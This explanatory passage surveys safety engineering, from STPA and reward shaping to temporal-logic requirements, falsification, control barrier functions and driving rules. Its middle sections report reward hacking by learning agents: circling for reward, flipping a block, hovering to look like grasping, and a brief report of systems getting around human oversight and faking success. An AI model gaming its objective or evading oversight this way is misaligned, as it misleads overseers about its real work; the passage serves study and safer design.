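The same thinking can apply to organisations and whole industries, such as a power grid whose voltage depends on rules for many separately owned plants, as in the Iberian blackout of 2025. Atherton (2005) applied it to aircraft engine controls in *System Theoretic Framework for Assuring Safety and Dependability*, a thesis that Leveson supervised. Atherton chose engine controls because, despite the industry's good safety record, engineers still found many design and requirements errors during development and after engines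 entered service.

Leveson does not see more analysis as always the answer, and in a 2020 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology she praised the way nuclear weapons are protected against accidental detonation. The protection relies on isolation, incompatibility and inoperability, and on simple mechanical devices. Its designers avoided software altogether. Bombs were involved in serious accidents, including those at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, but there was no nuclear detonation. Leveson contrasts this record with the much poorer reliability of newer, software-intensive systems, although she makes an exception for some real-time software, such as the Space Shuttle's onboard controls.

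The usual criticism of STPA is that it doesn't measure risk. It lists unsafe commands and scenarios without probabilities, and a large system can generate hundreds of them, so managers who can't afford to fix them all get little help in choosing which to fix. STPA alone also cannot show that a design meets regulators' numerical targets. In civil aviation, for example, a catastrophic failure condition should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Two teams can also draw different control structures for the same aircraft and find different hazards, and the method gives them no way to calculate what they missed.

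Leveson replies that for software and human decisions, the missing numbers would mostly be invented. A requirement that nobody wrote has no meaningful failure rate, and a calculation that leaves it out will make the design look safer than it is. The MAX partly supports this argument, because a formal safety assessment had judged the risk from MCAS acceptable based on an assumption about pilots. Engineers still have to decide what to fix first, so many use STPA to find hazards and probabilistic methods to estimate the likelihood of those with usable failure data. Leveson and other proponents report that STPA finds scenarios that older methods miss, but they are comparing counts of scenarios on paper, and it is much harder to establish how many accidents the extra ones would have caused.

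## Learning agents that exploited their rewards, 1998–2019

### How a small error in a reward becomes a habit

The A320's touchdown logic is a written rule that anyone can read and dispute. A program that learns by trial and error has no such rule to read in advance, because people write only the reward and the policy emerges from practice. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish article on teaching a computer to ride a bicycle, presented this as a great advantage, because the trainer doesn't need to know the right action in any situation, only which states are good and which to avoid. But if the reward favours a wrong action, nothing else in the training corrects it.

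A common learning method, Sarsa, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,].$$

Here *r* is the reward the agent just received, *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the longer the agent waits for it.

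If an action earns a small bonus that the designer did not intend, the agent's estimate of that action's value rises, and the agent takes it more often. The steps leading up to the action also gain value, because each step's estimate includes the estimate for the next step, so the agent learns to go wherever the bonus is. Many programs speed this up with a fading record of recent choices. Randløv gives a typical half-life of about 35 time steps for such a record, which means a choice made 35 steps before a reward gets about half as much credit as the latest one.

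The bonus can be tiny. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 at every step, collected forever, is worth 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. That is as much as an immediate prize of 1 and more than a prize of 1 that is 50 steps away, which is worth about 0.61. An error of one per cent of the prize can therefore determine the agent's behaviour. Short trials may not reveal the error, since the agent has to find the bonus by chance before it can learn to collect it.

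### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, working at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, simulated the bicycle on a computer and gave it a vertical front fork to keep the equations simple. At each time step the agent received the bicycle's lean, the angle of its handlebars, and how fast each was changing. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean.

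At first the agents' only task was to stay upright, and the only reward was a penalty for falling, which was crude but matched what the researchers wanted. The longest of one agent's first 151 rides covered seven metres. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they learned to balance, and Randløv stopped the training once an agent could balance for 1,000 seconds.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm wanted an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal as well as balance it. An agent that can barely balance will almost never reach a goal by chance, so they added a reward for driving towards it but no penalty for driving away. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their description of the result: the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

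The bicycle spends about half of each lap getting closer to the goal, which earns reward, and half getting further away, which carries no penalty. If the reward were proportional to the distance gained, a lap with a radius of 50 metres would earn as much as riding 100 metres straight towards a distant goal. Ten laps would earn as much as riding a kilometre, and the agent could keep circling to earn more. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function had rewarded this behaviour, and they went on to train agents that balanced and reached the goal.

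### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The agent's reward was the game's score, which players raise by hitting targets along the course. The game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had included it in an internal benchmark, assuming the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race quickly.

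The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, so anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that it raced better than people.

The score was a proxy that worked for human players because nearly all of them wanted to finish the race anyway. Krakovna and colleagues classify the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides learning. That term fits the bicycle better than the boat, because OpenAI's account mentions no separate reward for finishing, so the score was the boat's whole objective. Changing a bonus fixed the bicycle's reward, but removing the targets from the boat's reward would have left the agent with nothing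 to learn from.

OpenAI suggested letting the agent imitate human players, having people rate its attempts, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. The company warned that, with the last method, an agent that had learned from racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might apply a similarly small penalty in a setting where leaving the road is dangerous.

### An arm that flipped the block

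In a 2017 experiment, Ivaylo Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. The agent turned the red block upside down and left it on the table.

Ignoring the studs, a block stacked on another of the same height has its bottom face one block above the table, and so does a block lying upside down on the table. The written reward was therefore the same for both outcomes, and flipping a block is much easier than lifting it, aligning it and putting it down.

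The fault was an incomplete task description. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller one would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are obvious after seeing the flipped block, but people who stack blocks have no reason to think of them beforehand.

### How much these cases prove

All three cases happened in simulation and hurt nobody. They are evidence of how learning responds to a faulty reward, but they don't directly measure the risk from real machines. Few people would train a real bicycle by letting it fall 500 times, which does no damage in simulation.

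Krakovna maintains a public list of such behaviour, which contained around 60 examples in April 2020. Some involve mistaken human judgements or simulator bugs rather than badly written formulas. In one, people judged by video whether a simulated hand had grasped a ball, and the agent learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics. Krakovna and colleagues argue that real tasks contain similar false assumptions, as when a traffic planner assumes that the road network's software has no bugs. The list shows that many kinds of learner exploit their rewards. It cannot be used to estimate how often, because it draws on earlier lists and contributions from researchers, who are more likely to report a striking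 failure than a dull success.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared a few months before OpenAI's account of the boat, gave the field a shared vocabulary for these failures. Amodei and colleagues separated two results of a wrong objective: negative side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase, and reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its vision. They distinguished these problems from objectives that are right but impractical to check often, and from accidents caused by the learning process, such as dangerous exploration or unfamiliar surroundings. The paper described the problems informally, and formal definitions of when an agent can hack a reward came from 2022 onwards.

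### The shaping theorem

The bicycle's fault already had a mathematical remedy by 1999. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which bonuses a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer starts with a potential Φ(*s*), a number for each state that indicates how promising it is. For a move from state *s* to state *s*′, the designer then adds the bonus

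$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The theorem says that any policy that is best with this bonus is also best without it, and vice versa.

To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over a run through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ, where *t* is the number of steps:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\gamma^t\Phi(s_t) - \gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_{t-1})].$$

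Each middle term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_0).$$

This is a telescoping sum. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run can end, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. If a run never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In both cases the total bonus depends only on where the run began, so it shifts every policy's score by the same amount and cannot change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that looping therefore gains nothing.

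Klassen illustrates the theorem with a bicycle on a line of four positions followed by a goal. Each move loses 1 point, except the final move into the goal, which earns 100, and rewards are not discounted. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal except the final one. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the agent can gain points by moving back and forth. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 at each position and stays level on the final move, a step back loses an extra 3 points. The same detour then loses 2 points, as it did with no bonus.

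| Route from the first position | No bonus | Bonus for forward moves only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| 10 detours, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| 100 detours, then the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

The potential-based column is always 9 points above the first column because the potential is 9 points higher at the goal than at the start. In the middle column, an agent earns more the longer it dithers, and one that never reaches the goal can score without limit. The circling bicycle fits the same pattern. If its reward had been based on a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, the reward from the second half of each lap would have cancelled the reward from the first.

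Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of bonus is guaranteed to be safe. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task. In Klassen's example, with a forward bonus of 1.5 points, each detour would lose half a point, and the agent would still do best by riding straight to the goal. But that depends on the penalty for each move, so a designer would have to check the bonus again whenever the task changed. Audits more than twenty years after the theorem found risky shaping in published rewards for automated driving.

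### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that adding a potential-based bonus does not change which policy is best for the written reward, even if that reward is wrong. Adding such a bonus to the boat's score would have left circling in the lagoon as the better strategy. The designer also has to choose the potential. The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy, which nobody knows before solving the task, so Ng and colleagues used estimates in their experiments. On a grid where each move succeeded 80% of the time, the potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

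Policy invariance also does not determine what an agent will do while it learns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this with agents that could see only a small area around them. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap separates the agent from its goal on a nine-by-nine grid, and stepping into the lava ends the run. A potential based on the shortest open path made agents learn faster than they did with no bonus. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training.

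These deaths happen because the theorem requires the potential to be exactly zero wherever a run ends, including in the lava. The potential starts at −1 and rises towards zero near the goal, so halfway along, stepping into the lava earns an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best ordinary step earns about 0.12. The total bonus is the same either way, and only the goal adds a real reward, so the best policy still avoids the lava. An inexperienced agent hasn't learned that yet, and on a real machine each of its early mistakes would do some harm.

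Khabibullaev and Dandekar also deliberately reproduced the bicycle agent's error by giving a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares is worth about 2 points in discounted reward, while reaching the goal is worth less than 1. None of the agents in 20 runs learned the task. However, in a version of the task with a wall instead of lava, some agents with the shortest-path potential also got stuck in loops when their view was narrower. The guarantee applies to the best policy, which a learner may never find.

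The classical theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed. Bahrpeyma observes that many current systems revise their bonuses during training, for instance as value estimates improve or people give new feedback, so designers can't assume the original guarantee holds.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Safe shaping does not correct a mistake in the main reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) was one of the first proposals for a robot that does not take its written reward literally. Designers choose a reward by thinking about particular situations and checking that it leads to good behaviour there. The robot should therefore treat the written reward as evidence of what they want, and rely on it only as far as those situations support it.

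In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to favour dirt paths over grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. In use, the robot meets lava. Her reward has no penalty for lava because she never thought of it, so a robot that maximises the reward as written drives straight into the lava.

The inference requires a list of possible intended rewards. Each gives a weight to every feature of the world, such as time spent on grass or in lava. If *w* is one candidate set of weights, w̃ the weights that Alice wrote and M̃ the training environment, then

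$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\; P(w).$$

P(*w*) is how likely the candidate seemed before the robot saw Alice's reward. φ̃ lists how much of each feature the robot encounters, on average, when it follows Alice's reward in training, so *w*ᵀφ̃ is how well that behaviour scores if *w* is what Alice really wants. A candidate gains probability if this score is high. The number β is how skilled the robot assumes Alice is at writing rewards. Z̃(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward that Alice could have written, so that a candidate doesn't gain probability if all of those rewards would lead to high scores under it.

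The training maps contain grass, and Alice's reward steers the robot away from it, so candidates that favour grass lose probability. The maps contain no lava, so the amount of lava is zero whatever reward Alice writes, and the weight on lava does not affect the top or bottom of the fraction. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore stay as they were at the start.

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava, as an invented example shows. One route takes six steps, one of them in lava, and another takes ten steps around the lava. The robot loses 1 point per step and considers three weights for lava equally likely.

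| Weight on lava | Route through lava | Route around |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +20 | 14 | −10 |
| Average of the three | −6 | −10 |
| Worst of the three | −26 | −10 |

A robot that maximises its average score still drives through the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot choose the route with the best worst case, which goes around the lava. Robust control works in a similar way, but allows for a family of possible machines rather than possible objectives. Both methods give up some expected performance. If the lava turns out to be harmless, the robot has taken four unnecessary steps.

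The researchers tested the method on simulated maps that were 5% lava, after training on maps with none. When the robot had a reliable signal for each type of terrain, it avoided lava far better than a robot that followed the written reward literally. The method also handled a form of reward hacking in which two sensors agreed throughout training but disagreed in use, when one read new squares as grass and the other read them as the target. The robot using the method went to a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, the robot had no signal for lava, only raw observations of 50 numbers per square. The method still helped, but all the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

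Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot that avoids whatever its designer did not foresee will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, so they expected that later robots would have to ask the designer questions. They also acknowledged that the method has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, which was slow even on small maps, and that it works only if the list of candidate rewards includes something close to the intended one.

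### When the robot misreads the evidence

A robot that infers people's preferences from their choices can go badly wrong if it is mistaken about which options they had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye. A robot that assumes the shopper also noticed a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

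The same kind of formula shows how large the error can be. Suppose that a person who dislikes lava demonstrates a route for a robot. The person can only choose between crossing three squares of lava and crossing four, and chooses three. The robot wrongly believes that they could have crossed one, two or three squares. It starts out considering it equally likely that each square of lava is worth −1 or +1 to the person. With β at 1, a person choosing among the robot's three imagined routes would cross three squares about 9% of the time if they disliked lava and about 67% of the time if they liked it. The robot therefore becomes 88% sure that the person likes lava. If it had known the two real routes, it would have been 73% sure that the person dislikes lava.

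Freedman and colleagues ran simulations on four small maps with randomly chosen sets of options, and measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. In most runs it lost nothing, because the error was too small to change its route. The average loss was large (about 2.06) only when the robot's set contained a better option that the person lacked and left out some options the person had. Changing either condition brought the average down to 0.23 or to almost zero. A few disastrous runs caused the high average; in the worst, the robot lost 24.7. In those runs, the person's choice could be the worst option the robot had considered, which made the robot's beliefs less accurate.

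Another simulation tested a more realistic error, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal and so missed one that avoided lava altogether but ended elsewhere. The robot assumed that the person had seen the safe route and rejected it, and it lost 0.67 as a result.

The researchers suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options. In the invented example, adding the four-square route to the robot's list would reduce its confidence in its false belief from 88% to 73%, but it would still hold that belief.

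These experiments used demonstrations, not written rewards, so they do not directly measure how often inverse reward design fails. But that method has the same weak point in Z̃, which depends on the rewards the robot thinks its designer could have written. If Alice's software had offered no way to penalise grass, a robot that didn't know this could take the missing penalty as a sign that she doesn't mind grass. A false belief about the training maps would be just as harmful, because a robot that wrongly thought Alice had tested it near lava would conclude that she had left out the lava penalty on purpose. Inverse reward design therefore replaces the assumption that the written reward is right with assumptions about how somebody wrote it. These may be easier to get right, but an engineer still has to check them.

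### Newer agents

The learners in these works were weak by current standards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. The scientists involved tell 16 of these accounts for the first time. In some of the accounts, AI systems got around human oversight in physical manipulation tasks, or sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to appear successful when they were not. The collection also includes useful surprises, such as designs for quantum optics experiments that had seemed impossible.

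Dharna and colleagues conclude that models trained on internet-scale data still exploit faulty objectives, and that their wider abilities can make the problem worse. The accounts, like the entries in Krakovna's list, were selected because they were surprising, so they cannot show how common the behaviour is. Krakovna co-authored both collections. Unlike many demonstrations of misbehaviour, most of the accounts have the advantage of coming from people who were trying to do something else, rather than from tests that researchers staged to provoke an AI system. Researchers have since also used reinforcement learning well beyond games, to steer high-altitude balloons and to control the plasma in fusion reactors, where misbehaviour could damage equipment.

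## Formal requirements and the search for violations, 2004–2026

The CoastRunners boat earned an excellent score, the only measure its designers had. Engineers can avoid relying on a single score by separately specifying what a machine must always or never do, precisely enough for a computer to check. They then test or prove that its behaviour complies. If someone had required the boat to cross the finish line within five minutes, its first run in the lagoon would have violated that requirement.

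### Signal temporal logic and robustness

A temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how things change over time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes two that roboticists use. Linear temporal logic combines true-or-false statements, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, applies these operators to measured quantities such as distance and speed, and adds time limits.

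An STL requirement also has a numerical value, its robustness, which is positive if the behaviour meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. The size of the number is the margin. Suppose a robot must always keep more than 2 m away from people, and its distance at four moments is 5, 3, 2.4 and 4 m. The margins are 3, 1, 0.4 and 2 m, and "always" takes the smallest:

$$\rho = \min_t\,(d(t) - 2) = \min(3,\ 1,\ 0.4,\ 2) = 0.4\ \text{m}.$$

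An average would hide the close approach. Distances of 5.9, 3, 1.5 and 4 m have the same mean as the first set, 3.6 m, but their robustness is −0.5 m. The same happens in the refrigerated warehouse, where the requirement is "always below 7°C". Holding the store at 5°C gives a robustness of 2 degrees, while alternating between 2°C and 8°C gives −1 degree.

"Eventually" takes the largest margin instead of the smallest, because the requirement only has to be met at one moment. If the robot must also come within 1 m of its charger at some point in the first minute, and its closest approach is 0.7 m, that requirement has a robustness of 0.3 m. Joining two requirements with "and" takes the lower of their values, so the pair has a robustness of 0.3 m. This is awkward when the units differ. If a car has a margin of 0.4 in speed and 300 in engine revolutions per minute, the combined robustness is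 0.4, even though the two margins are not really comparable.

Robustness is useful for testing but risky to maximise. A robot that maximised only the robustness of the 2 m rule would get as far away from people as it could. Tumova and colleagues distinguish between treating a requirement as a constraint and including its robustness in the objective, which helps when no plan can fully satisfy the requirement.

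For small, discrete models, a computer can sometimes find a plan that meets a requirement or prove that none exists. It translates the requirement from linear temporal logic into an automaton (a machine that accepts only compliant sequences of events), combines this with a map of the robot's possible moves, and searches the result. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) claims correctness only relative to the translated specification, the way its words are matched with real objects, and the actions in the model. For STL and continuous motion, no general procedure can decide every case, so engineers often look for violations instead.

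### Falsification

The search for a violation is called falsification and usually runs in a loop. A program picks a starting state and some inputs, such as how far a driver presses the accelerator at each moment. A simulator calculates how the machine would respond, and a monitor computes the robustness of the result. If the robustness is below zero, the program has found a counterexample and stops. Otherwise it uses the results so far to choose inputs that are likely to give lower robustness, and tries again. Optimisers are good at finding behaviour that nobody thought of, which is a problem when training a robot but useful in testing.

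Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a simulated car that starts from rest and must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search can set the accelerator at seven moments, evenly spaced over 50 seconds, and the brake at three. Pressing the accelerator fully at the first three moments and releasing it by the fourth gives a top speed of 119.6 within the time limit and a robustness of 0.42. The third moment comes at about 17 seconds and the fourth at 25, so the accelerator is already being released when the 20 seconds run out. Full acceleration throughout takes the car to 120.2, a counterexample with a robustness of −0.21.

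That violation is hard to find by random search because even full acceleration only just breaks the limit, though a person could easily guess it. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the usual numerical search with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They gave it the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the moment at which each earlier attempt came closest to a violation. They compared it with tools from a 2025 competition, using 21 requirements and ten runs for each. The table shows results for four of these requirements, alongside those of random search and FReaK, a tool that learns a simpler model of the system and searches that model.

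| Requirement | Random search | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed limit | 0 of 10 runs | 10 runs, 4.8 simulations | 10 runs, 1.0 simulations |
| One requirement on following cars | 7 runs, 338.1 simulations | 10 runs, 110.5 simulations | 10 runs, 9.0 simulations |
| One requirement on gear changes | 1 run, 923 simulations | 10 runs, 8.7 simulations | 0 runs |
| Steam condenser | 0 runs | 10 runs, 45.1 simulations | 0 runs |

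The run counts give the number of runs that found a violation, and the simulation counts are averages over those runs. The language model came first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 requirements. On six of them it found a violation with its first simulation in every run. A purely numerical search could hardly do this, because it has no information about the system before its first result. The language model presumably starts with some, such as the fact that pressing an accelerator makes a car go faster.

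The last two rows of the table show that the language model found no violation in four of the 21 cases, although FReaK found one in all ten runs of each. The language model had only 100 simulations per run, against 1,500 for the other tools, so it might have found some of these violations with more simulations. Still, an engineer who had used only the language model would have had clean results for four faulty systems. A counterexample proves that a system can violate its requirement, at least in simulation, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

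### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function works while a machine is running, unlike testing, which happens before the machine goes into use. It changes any action that would take the machine out of a safe region. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a 1940s result by the mathematician Mitio Nagumo. The designer chooses a function *h* of the state *x* that is zero or more wherever the machine is safe and negative elsewhere. Nagumo showed that a system stays in the safe region if *h* never falls at the boundary, where *h* is zero.

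That condition restricts nothing until the last instant. Some later methods went to the other extreme and did not allow *h* to fall anywhere, so a robot 50 m from a person could never come closer. The modern condition sits in between. In every state there must be some action *u* that satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where the dot denotes the rate of change, and α is a function that is zero at zero and increases with *h*. The machine may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly.

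For the robot that must stay 2 m from people, suppose *h* is its distance from a person in metres, minus 2, and α(*h*) equals *h* per second. If the person stands still and the robot's controller sets its speed directly, the robot may approach no faster than *h* metres per second. Its limit is 3 m/s at 5 m and 0.4 m/s at 2.4 m, and at 2 m it must stop approaching. If a gust or a sensor error puts the robot at 1.9 m, it must back away under the inequality at 0.1 m/s or more. Ames and colleagues describe this recovery as a practical advantage, since noise and modelling errors can push a real machine across the safety boundary.

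The filter takes the action that the main controller proposes and finds the nearest one that satisfies the inequality. If the controller proposes approaching at 1 m/s, the filter leaves this unchanged at 5 m and cuts it to 0.4 m/s at 2.4 m. The filter works however the controller chose its action, so it can be added to a learned policy with a badly written reward. The robot may still go to the wrong place, but the filter keeps it at least 2 m from people.

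The simplest form of the filter assumes that the machine can carry out whatever action the filter picks. A heavy robot that moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop. If it is 2.4 m from a person, it will break the 2 m limit whatever it does next, even though *h* is still positive. The designer must therefore choose a different *h* that accounts for stopping distance. The 2 m rule also does not prevent the robot from hitting a glass door. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that the safe region means physical safety only if it excludes every failure state.

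### A safe distance for cars

Cars need a rule of this type that allows for stopping distance, and the best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argued that test driving could not show that a driverless car is safe enough. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and they wanted driverless cars to have a thousandth of that rate. Showing this would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. They thought simulation would not solve the problem either, because a simulator that accurately predicts how people react to one way of driving may be wrong about how they react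 to another.

RSS does not promise that a car will never be in an accident. A car hemmed in on all sides can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. The promise is that the car will never cause one, and that it will allow for reasonable mistakes by others, an idea that Mobileye's researchers took from the duty of care in law. For two cars in one lane, the rear car must keep a gap of at least

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

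or zero if the result is negative. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) sets out this formula and explains that it covers the worst case, so that the car doesn't have to guess what others intend. The speeds of the rear and front cars are *v*ᵣ and *v*_f. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers during its response time ρ if it is accelerating at the rate *a*. The third is its stopping distance when it then brakes at the rate *b*ᵣ. The front car's stopping distance, if it brakes as hard as it can at *b*_f, comes off the total.

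Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is one second, *a* is 2 m/s², *b*ᵣ is 4 m/s² and *b*_f is 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. If the designers assume that the rear car will also brake at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks to about 26 m. If worn tyres limit the rear car to 3 m/s², it needs about 77 m. The formula is the same in all three cases, but the result depends on values that somebody has to choose. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to agree on these values with regulators. They also wanted to avoid driving so defensive that it blocks traffic, which favours a smaller gap.

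An RSS rule pairs a condition, such as this gap, with a "proper response", such as braking when the gap gets too small. Mathematicians prove that a car that starts the response while the condition still holds will not collide. According to *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), such proofs are feasible because they treat each vehicle as a black box and leave out its internal software. They also simplify the road. The model in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in verifying RSS, ignores the road's geometry by measuring position along and across a lane.

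*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method's logic, describes two further limits. The proof for a single lane assumes that nothing arrives from outside the scenario (the "no comet" assumption). The proper response may also be harsh, because the rule does not account for comfort or fuel. Passengers would not want a car that brakes hard every time someone cuts in, so an engineer who adopts RSS still needs an ordinary objective for the rest of the driving, within the limits the rule sets.

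### Rulebooks

The many rules a car has to obey can conflict. A car should normally stay in its lane, but not if a child is in the way. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used on driverless cars at nuTonomy. Each rule measures how badly a drive breaks it, for instance by how far and for how long the car left its lane. A rulebook puts the rules in order of priority. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-priority rule.

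Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane and a pedestrian is standing beside it. Passing within the lane would take the car too close to the pedestrian, but crossing the centre line would not. If a rulebook ranks clearance from pedestrians above lane-keeping, the car crosses the line (assuming no other car is coming), however long it has to stay in the other lane. With a weighted sum, the result would depend on the weights and on how long the manoeuvre takes, so a long enough stay in the other lane could outweigh a near miss.

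If a strict order ranks the clearance rule above the lane rule, a car may drive any distance in the wrong lane to gain one more centimetre of clearance. Designers can avoid this by counting the clearance rule as broken only below some distance, such as 1.5 m, but that threshold then matters as much as a weight would. The order itself can also be wrong, as in the later recall of driverless cars that passed stopped school buses.

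Designers don't have to rank every pair of rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that two rules can be equivalent, or they can be incomparable, which leaves open which one matters more. Law and ethics also leave some conflicts open. But if one possible drive is better than another on the first of two incomparable rules and worse on the second, the rulebook does not rank the drives. Some other part of the software then determines which one the car takes, perhaps without anyone having thought about it.

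### Who checks the requirement

All of these methods assume that the requirement is right, and researchers often say that formal requirements are easier to get right because people can read them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested that claim in *STL* at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They first reviewed 25 papers that described temporal-logic specifications as understandable to people, and found that none had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

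They then asked 62 adults to check specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw a map and an STL specification of how the blue team could move, and had to decide whether every permitted plan would win. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or that it was invalid because it permitted a losing plan. They answered 30 questions and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score about 33%, and answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

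Participants usually recognized valid specifications but missed most of those that permitted a loss, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score a little higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

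In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people do better. They recruited 55 people for a similar game and asked them whether each specification was valid or invalid. Some had to support their answer by drawing routes for the blue agent. An answer of "valid" required three permitted routes that won, and "invalid" required one that lost. For one group, a program also checked whether each route was permitted.

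| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 45% earlier, but guessing would now give 50%, so the advantage over guessing had barely changed. The 65% also excludes eight people who gave up. In some cases the drawing may have misled people. When a specification was invalid, those who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn routes that it permitted. They had understood the rules and found winning plans but overlooked losing ones.

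These percentages may not apply to working engineers. Most participants were new to logic, all were new to the game, and they had only one session. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that experts in formal methods seldom practise this kind of checking. On the other hand, the specifications were shorter than a real robot would need, and everyone had been told the intended objective, which was simpler than one such as "drive considerately near cyclists".

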